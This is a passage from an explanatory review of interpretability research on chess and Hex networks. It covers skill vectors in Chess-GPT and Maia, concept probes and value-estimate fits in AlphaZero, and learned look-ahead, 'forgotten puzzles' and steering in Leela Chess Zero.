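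As the rating rose, blunders became less probable, but the heads affecting them were also 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, so greater confidence in good moves alone doesn't explain the shift. The measure doesn't distinguish heads that support a move from heads that suppress it, so the deeper heads could be helping to reject blunders. It also covers only attention, not the rest of each layer.

### Weak moves from the same information

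A low rating could make a network fail to represent important facts, or it could change how the network uses them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in Maia-2, an earlier version that takes ratings in 11 bands. They chose positions where the network blundered at the lowest rating but played the best move at higher ones. They then used linear probes to look for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces.

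Average probe accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept the standard deviation across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at one rating also worked at the others. This is less surprising because Maia-2 uses the rating only after an earlier part of the network has processed the board. The concepts also describe the current position, so a low rating might still disrupt calculations about later moves.

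Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, to choose the best move. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest rating, accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0%. The activations therefore contained the information needed for better moves even when the model played weakly. But this does not locate the cause of the weak play, because Maia-2 normally uses the same final layer at every rating.

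Sparse autoencoders did better here than in the board-editing experiment. Strengthening features associated with the relevant concept raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. Drawing attention to a threat may be easier than deleting one piece while leaving the rest of the board unchanged.

A layer retrained on one concept improved moves involving that concept, but usually did worse than the original on other concepts.

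### Is playing strength a goal?

Skill has some of the properties we would expect of an objective. Changing it affects how well a network plays but apparently not its representation of the board. When Karvonen subtracted the skill vector, almost all moves stayed legal, but the 16-layer network's score fell from 69.6% to 11.9%. In the Maia networks, changing the rating can also change which move a network selects in a given position. Karvonen's blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* contrasts a network "trying" to win with one emulating a weak player.

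A network can learn to estimate players' skill just because doing so improves its predictions of their moves. Suppose that 60% of weak players and 10% of strong players miss a threat to their queen, and that the two groups are equally common. A network that cannot tell the groups apart should give the mistake a probability of 35%, while one that can should give it 60% for weak players and 10% for strong ones. The correct answer is the move the player made, whether or not it helps them win.

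A player's identity can serve the same purpose. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten copies of Karvonen's larger network, each on the moves of a different grandmaster. Every copy became stronger than the original, although training rewarded it only for predicting its grandmaster's moves.

The random starts also support this explanation. Karvonen's networks played worse after them, and adding the skill vector partly corrected this. A system trying to win has no reason to play worse because the game began badly, so the networks seem to have been continuing the kind of game they had been given.

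Skill is also different from a player's objective. Beginners usually want to win too, so subtracting the skill vector should produce a beginner's mistakes, not deliberate losses. Either would lower the model's scores, but its moves could show which one happened. A beginner would usually take an undefended queen, while someone trying to lose might leave it alone and give away their own.

One can still reasonably say that the rating helps set the criterion for choosing moves, if that criterion is "play what a person with this rating would play". But skill is then a setting within an imitation task rather than a goal of winning. If Karvonen had trained the same networks on losing chess, a probe could probably still have distinguished strong players from weak ones, and adding the skill vector should have made the networks better at losing. The direction would represent skill at the game in the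 data, as defined by the players' aim. That aim hardly varies in ordinary chess games, so a probe has no contrasting examples to learn it from.

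## AlphaZero in chess and Hex: human concepts and the value estimate

AlphaZero's network receives the board as input and outputs a value estimate, so researchers don't have to look for either. The open questions are which properties of a position the network computes in between, and how far those properties account for the estimate.

AlphaZero's input for chess is a stack of 119 grids that describe the current position and the seven before it. The grids always show the board from the side of the player about to move, so the "mine" and "yours" labels that made Othello-GPT readable are built into the input. The network has 20 layers before its two heads. Each layer holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, 16,384 in all, and adds its results to the previous layer's activations.

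### Which concepts a probe can find

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function. The function adds up terms such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and space to give a total score, and most of the 93 concepts are versions of these terms for one player or one phase of the game. McGrath and colleagues also programmed 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value and whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if the player to move passed.

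McGrath and colleagues then fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points in training, always on positions from the same collection of human games. They call the resulting grid of scores for each concept a what–when–where plot, because it shows what the network represents, when in training it appears and where in the network. The edges of each plot provide two of the usual controls, the raw input (layer 0) and the untrained network (step 0). As a third control, they fitted probes to predict random numbers, and the score was zero everywhere.

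| Concept | How well a linear probe reads it |
|---|---|
| One player's material, by the textbook piece values | Easily, in every layer including the input, even before training |
| Stockfish's total evaluation | *r*² above 0.75 from about layer 10, after 64,000 training steps |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as the player's only bishop | Poorly, even in the best layer |

A few other concepts scored close to zero throughout. Piece counts are easy to read out because they are in the input, so that result is not evidence of learning. The score for the total evaluation is much more informative, because it was very low early in training and began to climb only after 16,000 steps, without AlphaZero ever seeing Stockfish or a human game.

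The probe still did not explain up to a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score, but some of its errors reflect well on AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays out an exchange before evaluating the result. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. In these positions, the probe was wrong only in that it disagreed with a formula that leaves captures to the search.

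Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. The difference between the two players' material is an exact weighted sum of the input, as in the losing-chess example, but the probes could recover it only after AlphaZero had been trained. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on the probe's weights, which lets a probe use only a small part of the activations. Probes for pawn concepts scored lowest, perhaps because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and the information is spread over more squares.

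Concepts that involve attacks become readable gradually. Each step of the network's computation combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop's path across the board. Probes for whether the player is in check, or can take the opponent's queen, improve over the early layers. The probe for a checkmate threat improves through the whole network. Since this concept depends on the opponent's next move, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search.

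Most scores stop rising at around layer 10, and a few fall. In the trained network, Stockfish's terms for threats and for *imbalance*, which compares the mix of pieces on each side, are easier to read in early layers than in late ones. The later layers may have used this information and dropped it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without human labels. Some early patterns clearly traced possible moves, but most in the later layers remain unexplained. Human concepts therefore describe the first half of the network best, and the layers just before the value estimate and the move are the least understood.

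### Whether the readable concepts matter

These probes show that a concept correlates with the network's activations, not that the network uses it, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compares representation and use more directly in Hex. It examines nine patterns that Hex players learn, using an AlphaZero-style agent for the 9×9 board saved at 21 points in its training. The simplest pattern is the *bridge*, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

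For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards and trained linear probes to distinguish boards with the pattern from boards where its pieces had been scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex. The probes did clearly better on the real boards for most patterns.

The behavioural tests used another 100 boards per pattern. In the test for the bridge, both players are close to completing a chain, and the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two cells. The agent wins if it answers in the other cell and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win.

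Probes were less reliable at detecting *dead cells*, Hex cells that can't affect the outcome whichever player fills them. The fully trained agent still played useless moves in about 25% of the tests. The reward was the same for any win, however many moves it took, so a wasted move in an already decided game didn't reduce it. Such moves look like a gap in understanding to a human player, and a researcher who assumed that the agent's objective was to win efficiently would be wrong.

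The agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes began to improve, although both levelled off near the end of training. This is surprising because, if the agent relied on the network's representation of a bridge to play bridges correctly, we would expect the representation to come first. Lovering and colleagues think the search explains the order. By trying out both replies, a search can find the winning one without the network recognising the pattern, and the network later learns to imitate the search. Consistent with this, the agent passed the tests earlier in training with search than with the policy head alone. A system can thus behave as though it has a concept while its network contains little trace of it, and the same could be true of a goal.

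Lovering and colleagues point out that the tests have a weakness, because an agent could pass all those for helpful patterns with one general rule, such as "interrupt a chain that is about to win". They also did not edit the activations to see whether damaging the representation of a bridge would make the agent misplay one.

Recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of a hand-written formula. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) trained such networks with and without the positions that contain a given concept, such as one player having an extra queen. The two versions then played each other, and Pálsson measured the concept's importance by the rating points lost when training left out those positions.

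The correlation between importance and probe accuracy was 0.69 for linear probes and 0.73 for neural-network probes. When Pálsson instead used the drop in probe accuracy from the normal network to the restricted one, the correlations rose to 0.83 and 0.92, respectively. This makes sense, because the drop excludes whatever a probe can read without the network having learned the concept.

These figures are rough. Pálsson plots only six concepts, and with so few points a correlation of 0.69 would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Removing every position with an extra queen also removes more than a concept, because the network is then never trained on a whole class of positions. But the result agrees with the earlier experiments in which language networks encoded tense even though their task did not require it.

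### Predicting the value estimate from concepts

McGrath and colleagues also ran the analysis in the other direction. Instead of predicting concepts from activations, they used the concepts to predict the output of the value head:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*)

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the values of the concepts in a position, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are fitted. The function tanh maps any number to one between −1 and +1, and the value head also ends with it. McGrath and colleagues fitted the formula to 100,000 positions at each stage of training. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising the squared error gave piece values that were too low.

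In the simplest version, the concepts are the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the textbook ratios used in the losing-chess example. AlphaZero learned these values without being given them, because extra pieces help to win games.

Take the earlier position in which the side to move has a rook and five pawns against a knight and four pawns. The differences are +1 pawn, −1 knight and +1 rook. Suppose, for illustration, that a pawn has a weight of 0.2, the other pieces follow the textbook ratios and *b* is zero. Then

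*v̂* = tanh(0.2 − 0.6 + 1.0) = tanh(0.6) ≈ **0.54**

If a loss counts as 0, a draw as ½ and a win as 1, this is an expected score of (1 + 0.54)/2, or 77%.

Because of the tanh, maximising the value estimate is different from maximising material. Suppose the player can keep this three-pawn advantage or take a gamble with even chances of ending up twelve pawns ahead, by winning a queen, or three pawns behind. A program that maximised material would gamble, because the average material balance would rise from +3 to +4.5. A program that maximised the expected result would keep its advantage, because the gamble would lower the average value estimate from 0.54 to (0.98 − 0.54)/2 = 0.22.

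The second version of the formula uses six of Stockfish's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable, and repeated the analysis over three training runs.

| Training steps | What predicts the value estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the six terms |
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to have an effect |
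| Past 8,000 | King safety, mobility and threats have small effects |
| 32,000 and later | King safety, mobility and threats become much more important |

McGrath and colleagues found that material was the dominant term early in training, that space kept a fairly low weight, and that imbalance never mattered much. Imbalance is one of the terms that probes could read in the early layers but not in the last, which fits the idea that the value head does not use it directly.

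Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, reached a similar account by studying games between versions of AlphaZero saved at different stages of training, before he saw the other results. The version from training step 16,000 misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. That version judged material well but underestimated attacks on its king by the version from step 64,000, which would sacrifice pieces to attack.

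This agreement makes it more likely that the weights reflect how AlphaZero played, but the weights don't show that the value head computes these terms and adds them up. Stockfish's terms overlap, since a player with more pieces usually has more mobility, so the fit has to divide the weight between them.

### What the concepts leave out

McGrath and colleagues report how the weights changed but not how closely the formula matched the value estimate, so we don't know how much of AlphaZero's estimate it leaves unexplained. The nearest measurement comes from Pálsson, who fitted a weighted sum of 13 Stockfish terms to the evaluation of Stockfish's own neural network. The terms explained 49.7% of the variation in the network's evaluation and 99.9% in the hand-written evaluation, as expected, since the hand-written evaluation is the sum of those terms.

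About half of the network's evaluation therefore seems to lie outside the human formula. The share may be smaller, since Pálsson's separate estimates of each term's contribution add up to about 75%. AlphaZero's figure could be quite different, since its network is far larger and learned from self-play.

The unexplained part includes real chess knowledge. King safety contributed less than a quarter as much to the neural network's evaluation as to the hand-written one, and probes recovered Stockfish's king-safety term poorly. The network probably has a better measure of king safety than that term, rather than neglecting the king. Pálsson examined positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, and found that the hand-written one often overrated attacks on the king that the network evaluated correctly. The network also detected knight forks and promoting pawns that the hand-written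 evaluation could find only with search.

If the best networks evaluate positions in ways that human formulas miss, people might be able to learn from them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such knowledge without choosing the concepts in advance. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play that the search chose with a line that it rejected. They then looked for a vector *u*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

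*u* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *u* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen and the rejected line. Such a vector measures something that the chosen line has more of. With the inequality reversed, it measures something that the chosen line avoids.

This produces many vectors, most of them useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice:

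- **Can another network learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's activations, once using human games and once using AlphaZero's own. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

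Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

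Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3 straight away. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the textbook count. White is still better because the pawn move weakened Black's king, but would be lost if Black had not made that move.

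The improvement is encouraging but hard to explain. Schut and colleagues note that the sample is small and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison with random AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out, but only the experiment with the early network included one. The concepts are also unclear. Schut and colleagues describe one as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, which could describe a good deal of strong chess.

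### What a value estimate tells us

Schut and colleagues' vectors come closer than anything else in these studies to reasons for choosing a move, but they describe intermediate aims, such as gaining space or provoking a weakness. Schut and colleagues write that the final aim, getting the best result, "is the same across states". They based this on how AlphaZero works rather than on its activations. A single vector that ranked the chosen line above the rejected one in *every* position would be closer to an overall criterion, though it might just be another copy of the value estimate.

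The value estimate is the easiest quantity in the network to read because it is an output, but we can interpret it because we know how AlphaZero was trained. An output of 0.54 means an expected score of 77% only because training scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1. Without that information, it is a number that goes up when one side has more pieces. As with the two heads in the losing-chess example, a close fit to piece counts can't show whether the program seeks high values or avoids them.

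Even when the reward is known, a value estimate leaves out preferences that matter in practice. An estimate of 0 could mean a certain draw or an equal chance of winning and losing. A player who must win the last game of a tournament would choose the equal chance, while one who needs only a draw would choose the certain draw. AlphaZero's training scored these prospects equally, so we shouldn't expect its value estimate to distinguish them.

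The reward does not determine the moves either. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave the knight move to f6 a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 8% and strongly favored a pawn move to a6. Grandmasters consider the moves about equally good. The networks had learned different ways to pursue the same reward, but someone who saw only their moves might infer that they had different aims.

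None of these studies changed AlphaZero's value estimate to see whether the policy head's moves would also change, so they don't show whether the estimate guides the choice of move without search.

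## Leela Chess Zero: future moves, evaluation and move choice

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero's, its network has a policy head and a value head. Because its weights are public, researchers have been able to study whether the network's moves without search follow its own estimates of who is winning, a question the AlphaZero studies left open. The moves do not follow those estimates in several thousand chess puzzles.

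### One list of activations per square

Most of this work uses a version of the network with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 100 million weights. Like Maia-3, it is a transformer with one unit per square. Each square has 768 activations, and the 24 attention heads in each layer carry information between squares. As in AlphaZero, the input shows the board from the perspective of the player to move.

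The policy head turns each square's final activations into two lists of numbers, **a** for the square as the start of a move and **b** for the square as its destination. The score of a move from square *i* to square *j* is

score = **a**ᵢ · **b**ⱼ

and the head converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. A move's score therefore depends directly on the final activations of just two squares. The value head combines all 64 squares into three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. A third head forecasts how long the game will last, and Leela's search can use this forecast to favour quicker wins. AlphaZero's search had no such term, so even the objectives that the designers wrote down differ slightly between the two programs.

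Training follows AlphaZero's scheme, except that the network in these experiments learned from games played by an earlier Leela network rather than from its own.

### The move after next

McGrath and colleagues had concluded that AlphaZero's network computes at least one move ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for something longer in Leela. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and kept a puzzle only if it passed three tests:

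- A much smaller Leela network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less.
- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

This left about 22,500 positions that Leela solves, that are hard to solve by simple rules of thumb, and in which the opponent has an obvious reply. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move, its activations on h4 should affect that choice.

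To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each position, with one small change such as an extra pawn. They selected changes that spoiled the winning move for the full network but hardly affected the small network. They then used activation patching: they ran the full network on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted copy. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

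In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The square that differed in the corrupted copy and the first move's destination, which the policy head reads, were also bound to matter at some point. Among the remaining 61 squares, the most influential one in each position lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

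After layer 12, the first move's destination becomes the important square. Attention head 12 in that layer carries some of the information to that square. The head computes 4,096 numbers that set how much each square draws on every square. Zeroing the number that links the third move's destination to the first move's destination lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had much less effect.

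Jenner and colleagues found 78 other heads that follow the way particular pieces move, linking squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In longer puzzles, they blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. For a rook going to h4, this would hide what the rook attacks from h4. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

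They could also read the third move directly. Given the first move's destination *t*, their probe scored every square *y* as

score(*y*) = (*U* **h**ᵧ) · (*V* **h**ₜ) + *c*

where **h** stands for a square's activations and the probe learns *U*, *V* and *c*. This is more than a weighted sum, because it multiplies activations from two squares, but an attention head compares squares in the same way. The probe named the correct destination in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. This look-ahead serves both heads. When Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the value head's win probability instead, they found similar effects.

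They don't claim to know the algorithm the network uses, and they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely. They also followed only the correct line in each puzzle, so their results don't show whether the network compares that line with others.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and to alternatives. Probes could still read the fifth move. Their accuracy for the seventh was low, though better than on an untrained network, and Cruz places the limit of the look-ahead near that move. The results depended heavily on the kind of puzzle. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. In puzzles where the first three moves all went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

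To study alternative lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles and corrupted the squares that belonged to one line. The network often switched to the other line, so it seems to compute more than one at a time. A program also needs some way of ranking two lines to choose between them. These experiments locate the lines but don't identify the standard the network uses to pick one.

### Evaluation in the last layer

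The value estimate is the natural candidate for that standard, and researchers can find it inside the network as well as at its output. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a later Leela network that also has 15 layers but 1,024 activations per square. For each attention and feed-forward part of the network, they trained a replacement to reproduce its output from a list of 16,384 features, of which only 30 could be active on any square. These replacements imitate the computation that produces the activations, whereas the sparse autoencoders in earlier chess experiments described the activations themselves.

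Training used no labels. Lin and colleagues looked at where a feature was most active, wrote a rule to describe it, and tested the rule on other positions. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. *Recall* is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active.

| Layer | When the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | On an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
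| 0 | On one of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | On every square, if the predicted value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| 14 | On every square, if the predicted value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

If these values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as AlphaZero's do, a value of 0.8 means an expected score of 90%. The network thus has features for "winning" and "losing" that are nearly as easy to describe as its features for pieces. The "winning" feature misses more than half of the squares that its rule covers, perhaps because other features cover some of them. Lin and colleagues also attribute low recall to rules that are too coarse.

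Evaluation is readable in the last layer, as expected, since the value head computes its output from those activations. The two features separate only the extremes, whereas many choices in chess are between moves that leave the position roughly level. The method also leaves out some of the computation, because the replacements for some parts reproduce little more than 60% of the variation in their output.

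Treating these features as an objective also has a more basic problem. The value of the current position is the same whichever move the player is considering, so a program that chooses moves by value has to compare the positions they lead to. Leela's search does this by running the network again on each new position, but the policy head must produce its answer in a single run.

### Solutions that the last layer drops

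Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which applies a network's output head to its intermediate activations. To read out the policy after layer *k*, they set the attention and feed-forward outputs in every later layer to zero, then ran the policy head. They kept the steps that rescale the activations, because the policy head expects activations on the scale they produce.

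The method needs no training. A trained readout would learn to reproduce the network's final answer, which would hide any disagreement between the layers. Sandmann and colleagues checked that the readouts were meaningful by playing them against each other.

| Policy read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

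Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, levels off in the middle layers and rises steeply in the final ones. Later layers play better overall, but an earlier layer sometimes solves a puzzle that the full network gets wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases *forgotten puzzles*.

They collected 8,648 such puzzles, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. In each, the correct first move was the most probable one after some intermediate layer but not after the last. The full network also had to give the player's later moves a probability above 50% once it was given the first move, so it could find the rest of the winning line. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

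In one forgotten puzzle, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check, and checkmate follows on Black's next move. The full network's preferred move is to retreat the queen to c8.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 9 | 56.1% | 0.03% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 | 5.8% | 37.0% |

This is typical of the forgotten puzzles. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network chooses a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked.

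The example also suggests a simpler explanation, that the network never worked out the solution it seems to drop. Capturing on f1 was already the top move after layer 0, long before the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found. The early readouts play weakly and favor captures, so they will sometimes select a good sacrifice only because it is a capture. Later layers may then discard the move because it appears to lose a queen, without ever having found the mate.

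Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe could read the third move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In the example, zeroing one attention number in head 12 of layer 12 cut the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the solution's remaining probability depended largely on look-ahead.

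They ran a stricter test on 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the solution was still the top move after layer 13. Zeroing the same attention number removed the solution from the top in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 numbers. When they also cut a second head that carries similar information, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. They reasonably treat these figures as lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Their direct evidence that the solution depended on look-ahead therefore covers a large minority of these puzzles, not most forgotten puzzles.

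The results rule out the idea that look-ahead fails in these positions. They also strengthen the original finding, which came only from puzzles that the network solved.

### What the value head predicts

The value head is much better than the policy head at recognising these solutions, but only after the move has been played. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after the correct move and after the network's preferred move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning for the player after the correct move. In the example, its estimate of Black's chance of winning is 99.8% after the queen capture and at most 0.3% after any other move.

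But before anyone moves, the value head gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. The averages show the same pattern.

| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Given the same input, then, the outputs of the two heads are broadly consistent. The policy head does not select the winning move, and the value head does not predict a win. Their outputs conflict when the value head receives the position one move later, which was not in the policy head's input.

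Sandmann and colleagues explain the low estimates with the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a position is the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each move:

*V*(*s*) = Σ π(*m*) · *V*(*s* → *m*)

Here π(*m*) is the policy's probability for move *m*, and *V*(*s* → *m*) is the value, for the same player, after that move. On average, the policy gives the solution a probability of 16.9%, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%. The solution therefore contributes 12.8 percentage points, and the other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. That estimate is about right for a player who would probably miss the solution.

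The value head's estimate before the move is still too low by the standard of its training. It learned from games in which the search chose the moves, and the search would find nearly all of these solutions. The value head therefore also fails to account for something in these positions.

### The training target

A network can play a bad move because its training rewarded that move. To test for this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from each puzzle with the settings used to generate the network's training data. This gave the probabilities that the policy head would have learned to match if the position had come up in training.

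On forgotten puzzles, these targets gave the correct move an average probability of 93.1% and ranked it first in 99.4% of cases. The readout after layer 13 had a lower policy training loss than the final output on 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but on only 7.3% of solved ones. The last layer usually improves the policy, as the ratings also show, but on most forgotten puzzles it moves the policy away from these targets.

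Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network is at fault rather than its training objective. These positions probably never occurred in training, so the network had to generalise from others. In ordinary positions, a move that gives up a queen is usually bad, so a layer that lowers the probability of such moves reduces the loss on average.

They also measured how much search the full engine needs to correct the mistake. The search budget is the number of positions the network may evaluate. With a budget of one, the engine plays the policy's top move. In the second version, the policy head reads from layer 13 and nothing else changes.

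| Search budget | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal network | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search recovers the solution because the value head rates the resulting position highly. The same weights therefore produce different moves depending on whether a program outside the network compares the values.

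### Measuring a preference for safe moves

If neither the value head nor the training target accounts for these choices, something else in the network must. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned bias towards safety and measured it with the Stockfish concepts that McGrath and colleagues had used on AlphaZero. They did not probe the activations for these concepts. They asked how much the moves favoured by each layer would change a concept such as king safety:

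Δ*c*ₗ = Σ πₗ(*m*) · [*c*(*s*′) − *c*(*s*)]

Here πₗ(*m*) is the probability that the readout after layer *l* gives to move *m*, *s* is the current position, *s*′ is the position after the move, and *c* is the concept's score from the mover's point of view. The sum runs over all legal moves.

Suppose a player has three legal moves, which change the safety of their king by +20, 0 and −40 hundredths of a pawn. A layer's preference for king safety is the average of these changes, weighted by the probability it gives each move. If a middle layer gives the moves probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, its preference is 4 + 0 − 24 = −20. If the last layer gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, its preference is 14 + 0 − 4 = +10. The last layer gives more probability to the safest move, although the board and the king-safety scores are the same for both layers.

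On average across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

This measure describes moves but not the reasons for them. A network that never represented king safety could still score highly if good moves happened to protect the king. Later layers also play much better chess, so part of the shift may just reflect stronger play.

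Steering provides a more direct test. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated the gradient of the full network's preference with respect to that layer's activations. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise the preference fastest. They averaged it over all squares and 10,000 positions, which gave one list of 768 numbers, and scaled it to unit length to get **v**. The intervention is

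**h**′ = **h** + α · *n* · **v**

where **h** is a square's activations, *n* is the average size of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. They made the same change on all 64 squares. A negative α makes the network favour the concept less.

They chose the setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The best setting acted on layer 13, just before the last layer, and reduced the weight on limiting the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5. The steered network solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

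On the general set, steering raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than restore dropped solutions. These figures imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten.

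Chess puzzles usually reward aggression, so a change that made any player bolder might raise its score, whether or not that player had a hidden bias towards safety. Sandmann and colleagues found that 50 random directions helped much less, but this does not rule out that explanation, because a random direction does not make a player bolder. A better control was to check whether the concepts merely stand for captures, checks and sacrifices. Concepts that tracked these moves more closely did tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But the concepts for threats and the exposure of the opponent's king worked better than this correlation would predict, and the concept for the safety of the player's own king worked only slightly better than predicted.

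Steering in layer 2 worked nearly as well as steering in layer 13, and about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to help mainly by weakening whatever the last layer does, rather than by letting the network find better solutions sooner.

A learned bias towards safe moves is a plausible explanation for most forgotten puzzles, but Sandmann and colleagues say they cannot describe how the network implements it. They also note that they ran the causal experiments on one network and that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents.

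### A missed mate in one

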